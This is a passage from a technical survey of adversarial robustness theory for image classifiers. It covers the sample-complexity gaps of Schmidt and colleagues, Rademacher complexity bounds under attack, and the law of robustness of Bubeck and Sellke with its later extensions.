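2. The attacker subtracts the estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one.
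3. What remains of θ is equally likely to point either way, so new inputs from the two classes have the same distribution given the training data. No classifier can tell them apart.
4. The budget allows this attack if no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one, which is where the logarithm comes from.

One perturbation per class therefore works against every method trained on the same data.

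Because of the logarithm, with σ chosen as in the table and a budget of 0.25, the theorem rules out nothing, even for a single example, until d is close to a million. The lower bound supports the growth rate, but the sample sizes in the table apply only to averaging.

### When thresholding removes the cost

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Coordinate i equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where θ is an unknown list of signs. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for 1% ordinary error.

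Linear classifiers again need much more data to be robust. The learner can't reliably determine any single sign in θ, so the weights' contributions partly cancel in w·θ but add up in ‖w‖₁. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for budgets of order τ, every linear method needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, regardless of how much data it is trained on.

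A non-linear classifier solves the problem by first replacing each coordinate with its sign, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and then applying the weights learned from one example. At d = 3,072, one example gives 1% error when τ is about 0.10. At that τ, the average margin of the linear classifier learned from one example falls to zero at a perturbation budget of about 0.04, and that of a linear classifier with perfect weights falls to zero at about 0.20. The non-linear classifier keeps its 1% error at every budget below 1.

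The number of examples needed depends on whether the model class contains a function that the attack does not affect. In the Gaussian model, no choice of model class helps, because the lower bound applies to all classifiers.

MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so the digits resemble data from the second model. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and found that the network needed far fewer images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, the thresholds gave nearly the best robustness then known against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholds made no significant difference.

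### Do real datasets have too few images?

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether real images show a similar gap by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

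Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also overfit badly. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report that such a network can reach 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. This suggests that the network had enough capacity to be robust on the training images but didn't learn a rule that generalises to new ones. It doesn't prove that the network would learn such a rule from more data, since a network can also memorise images that are far enough apart.

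The extra data may not need labels. In the example with d = 150,528, the classifier learned from one labelled input is right 99% of the time. If it labels 14 new inputs, there is about an 87% chance that all 14 labels are correct, in which case averaging these examples works as well as averaging 14 examples that came with labels. In separate 2019 papers, Yair Carmon and Runtian Zhai, each with colleagues, argued that unlabelled data can supply much of the data that robust learning needs.

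In the Gaussian model, generated inputs help only if the generator learned from additional data or has useful assumptions built in, for example that θ is sparse. Otherwise, a generator that estimates θ from the same n examples can produce any number of new inputs around its estimate, but averaging them only recovers that estimate, including its errors. An image generator might well have useful assumptions built in, so we can't tell from the Gaussian calculation whether generated photographs help.

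### Rademacher complexity

The Gaussian results describe particular distributions. For other data, theorists bound the gap between training and test loss with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Flip a coin sᵢ = ±1 for each training example and find the function whose outputs match the coins best. The complexity is the average result:

average over coins of [ max over f in the class of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

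A class that can match any pattern of coin flips can also memorise the training set. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is, with high probability, at most the sum of the training loss, twice the complexity of the losses, and a term of order 1/√n. The same bound holds if worst-case losses replace the ordinary losses throughout, including in the complexity term.

For a linear classifier, the relevant function is the worst-case margin, y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Matching it against the coins gives

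w·u − ε s̄ ‖w‖₁,

where u is the average of sᵢyᵢxᵢ and s̄ is the average of the coins. The first term gives the ordinary complexity. In the second, s̄ has a typical size of 1/√n. If the weights have an lp norm of at most W, their l1 norm is largest when all d have equal size, and it is then W d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attack therefore adds at most

ε W d^(1/q) / √n.

Yin and colleagues prove this bound and a lower bound of the same form, so the term is unavoidable up to a constant. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) halves the constant in the upper bound and extends the result to perturbations in any lp norm.

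The extra term grows as √d under an l2 limit on the weights (p = 2), while an l1 limit (p = 1) removes the dimension factor. In MNIST experiments with 1,000 training images, Yin and colleagues found that penalising the l1 norm reduced the gap between training and test performance under attack. Adversarial training of a linear model already discourages a large l1 norm.

Limiting the l1 norm of the weights to W helps only if a classifier with small l1 norm fits the data. If the limit must allow dense weight vectors with l2 norm one, W has to be of order √d, and the bound again grows with dimension.

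In the l2 result, the ordinary complexity can grow with dimension as fast as the attack's contribution. It is at most W/√n times the root-mean-square length of the inputs, which grows as √d when coordinates are of order one. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7, so the ordinary term is up to 27.7W/√n, and the attack at 8/255 adds at most 0.87W/√n. The attack's share grows with dimension only if the budget stays fixed while the coordinates shrink.

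This theory doesn't explain the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. The bound guarantees low ordinary error in that model only once n is well above σ², which is already of order √d. Ordinary learning succeeds with one example because its error is far below the bound, while the error of robust learning is not.

### Bounds for neural networks

For networks, Yin and colleagues limit the product of the layers' spectral norms to r and prove that the complexity under attack is at least of order

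r · (root-mean-square input length + ε√d) / √n.

The term ε√d is the l2 length of a full sign step, so it compares with the ordinary term in the same way as for linear classifiers.

Upper bounds are harder to prove because no formula gives the worst-case margin. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replace the margin with a semidefinite bound, and obtain a guarantee with no explicit power of d if the first layer has a small l1 norm. But their result compares the test loss with the surrogate loss on the training set, and this surrogate loss can be much higher than the loss under the true worst-case attack. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such results can't bound the gap between robust training and test loss.

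Awasthi and colleagues bound the true worst case for one hidden layer of k units. Their bound has an extra factor of about √(d(k + 1) log 36) compared with the linear result, which is about 1,050 for d = 3,072 and 100 units. At that size, even with an l1 limit on each unit and 50,000 training images, the bound on the error rate exceeds 1 for every possible choice of weights. Bringing it below 1 would take about 4.7 million images. A second bound replaces this factor with quantities computed from the data, but it doesn't cover l-infinity.

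Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, reports that Xiao and colleagues have since removed the extra √d factor for deep networks and matched the best bound for ordinary learning. Their result can remove only factors beyond the ε√d in Yin and colleagues' lower bound, not the ε√d itself.

Even a bound that matches the ordinary one may not predict how networks behave in practice. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training set. As the width changed, the average distance from the inputs to the decision boundary tracked test accuracy well, but weight norms, on which most of these bounds mainly depend, did not. *The Price of Robustness* also cites a comparison of more than forty complexity measures in which many norm-based ones were negatively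 correlated with generalisation. These tests concern accuracy without an attack, but a measure that fails to predict that is a poor candidate for the harder task of predicting accuracy under attack.

### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require larger models. A model with n adjustable parameters can usually fit n training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. Their inputs have length about one and satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of the input stays close to its average. The labels contain noise. If a model with p parameters has a training error below the noise level by a fixed amount, then with high probability its l2 Lipschitz constant is at least of order

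√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A constant of order one therefore requires p to be about nd. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is 154 million.

The proof starts with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, either the set of inputs where the function is near +1 or the set where it is near −1 has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The function therefore fits all n labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p bounded parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

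A simple construction shows that nd parameters are also enough. The model stores all n training inputs and places a smooth bump of the right sign around each one. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so the bumps don't interfere.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, where robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150 instead of 784. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. They call the comparison highly speculative. The prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension, and the theorem's constants are too weak to give a specific number. With Peter's explicit constants, Gaussian inputs and p = n,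 the guaranteed Lipschitz constant at d = 3,072 is at most 0.055.

Bubeck and Sellke used enormous weights to build three-layer networks that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units, however large their weights are. Peter extends the law, at the same rate, to several kinds of data, including samples that depend on one another.

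Size alone does not always make a model robust. Peter cites a result of Bombari and colleagues in which a model built on random features stays fragile at every size. The law also does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level. It concerns only the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small.

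### Does the law hold for l-infinity?

The l-infinity Lipschitz constant is also at least of order √(nd/p). A perturbation's l-infinity norm never exceeds its l2 norm, so the change in score per unit of l-infinity norm is at least as large as the change per unit of l2 norm.

This bound is weak for unit-length inputs, however. Their coordinates have a typical size of 1/√d, so an l-infinity constant of √d still allows a flipping radius as large as the coordinates. The bound exceeds √d only when p is below n. It would be √d times stronger if the function's steepest gradient were dense, but the law doesn't imply that the gradient is dense.

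A variant of the bump construction shows that the requirement of nd parameters fails in l-infinity for some data. If 50,000 inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with variance one, any 40 coordinates are almost certainly enough to keep every pair at least 1 apart in l-infinity. A model can store only those 40 coordinates and a label for each input, about 2 million numbers, and place a cube-shaped bump of radius ½ around each stored point. This model fits every label, and no perturbation smaller than ½ changes its prediction on a training input. The l2 law would require about 154 million parameters at d = 3,072 for comparable smoothness.

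The reason is the same as for concentration of measure, where a single coordinate gives the slowest growth in l-infinity. Bubeck and Sellke believe that some variant of their law holds for l-infinity, but for independent coordinates it can't include the full factor d. Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so 40 pixels may separate real images less well. Networks trained by gradient descent also usually spread their weights more widely than this construction does.

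### From fitting the data to robust generalisation

Von Berg and colleagues use the average l2 distance to the decision boundary instead of a Lipschitz constant, because the constant depends on the scale of the score. For inputs of length about one, they prove that if a classifier's training error is below the best achievable error rate, its average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is at least n and measures the logarithm of the number of classifiers available. When p = n, this bound is of order 1/√d, the same relative distance as in a random network. In their experiments, the distance grew with network width and then levelled off, though test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 50%.

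*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) notes that these laws concern fitting the training set, while users care about robustness on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for squared loss and perturbations of l2 length at most ρ.

The argument begins with a model that fits noisy labels too well. On new inputs, its robust loss is at least the noise variance σ². On the training set, a model with Lipschitz constant L and ordinary loss R has a robust loss of at most (√R + Lρ)². If σ² = 0.25 and R = 0.09, the robust training loss is lower than the robust test loss whenever Lρ is below 0.2. A smooth model that overfits must therefore have a robust generalisation gap, which implies a large Rademacher complexity.

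More and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives the corresponding law for ordinary loss, in which L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). More and colleagues find the same order for the robust loss. For models with a small robust loss, their bound also depends on ρ and weakens as ρ grows.

Both results are nearly vacuous in high dimension. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004. The second bound is positive only if n^(−1/d), times a constant that depends on d, is smaller than the amount by which the model overfits. If that constant is 1, this requires more than 2^3072 training images at d = 3,072.
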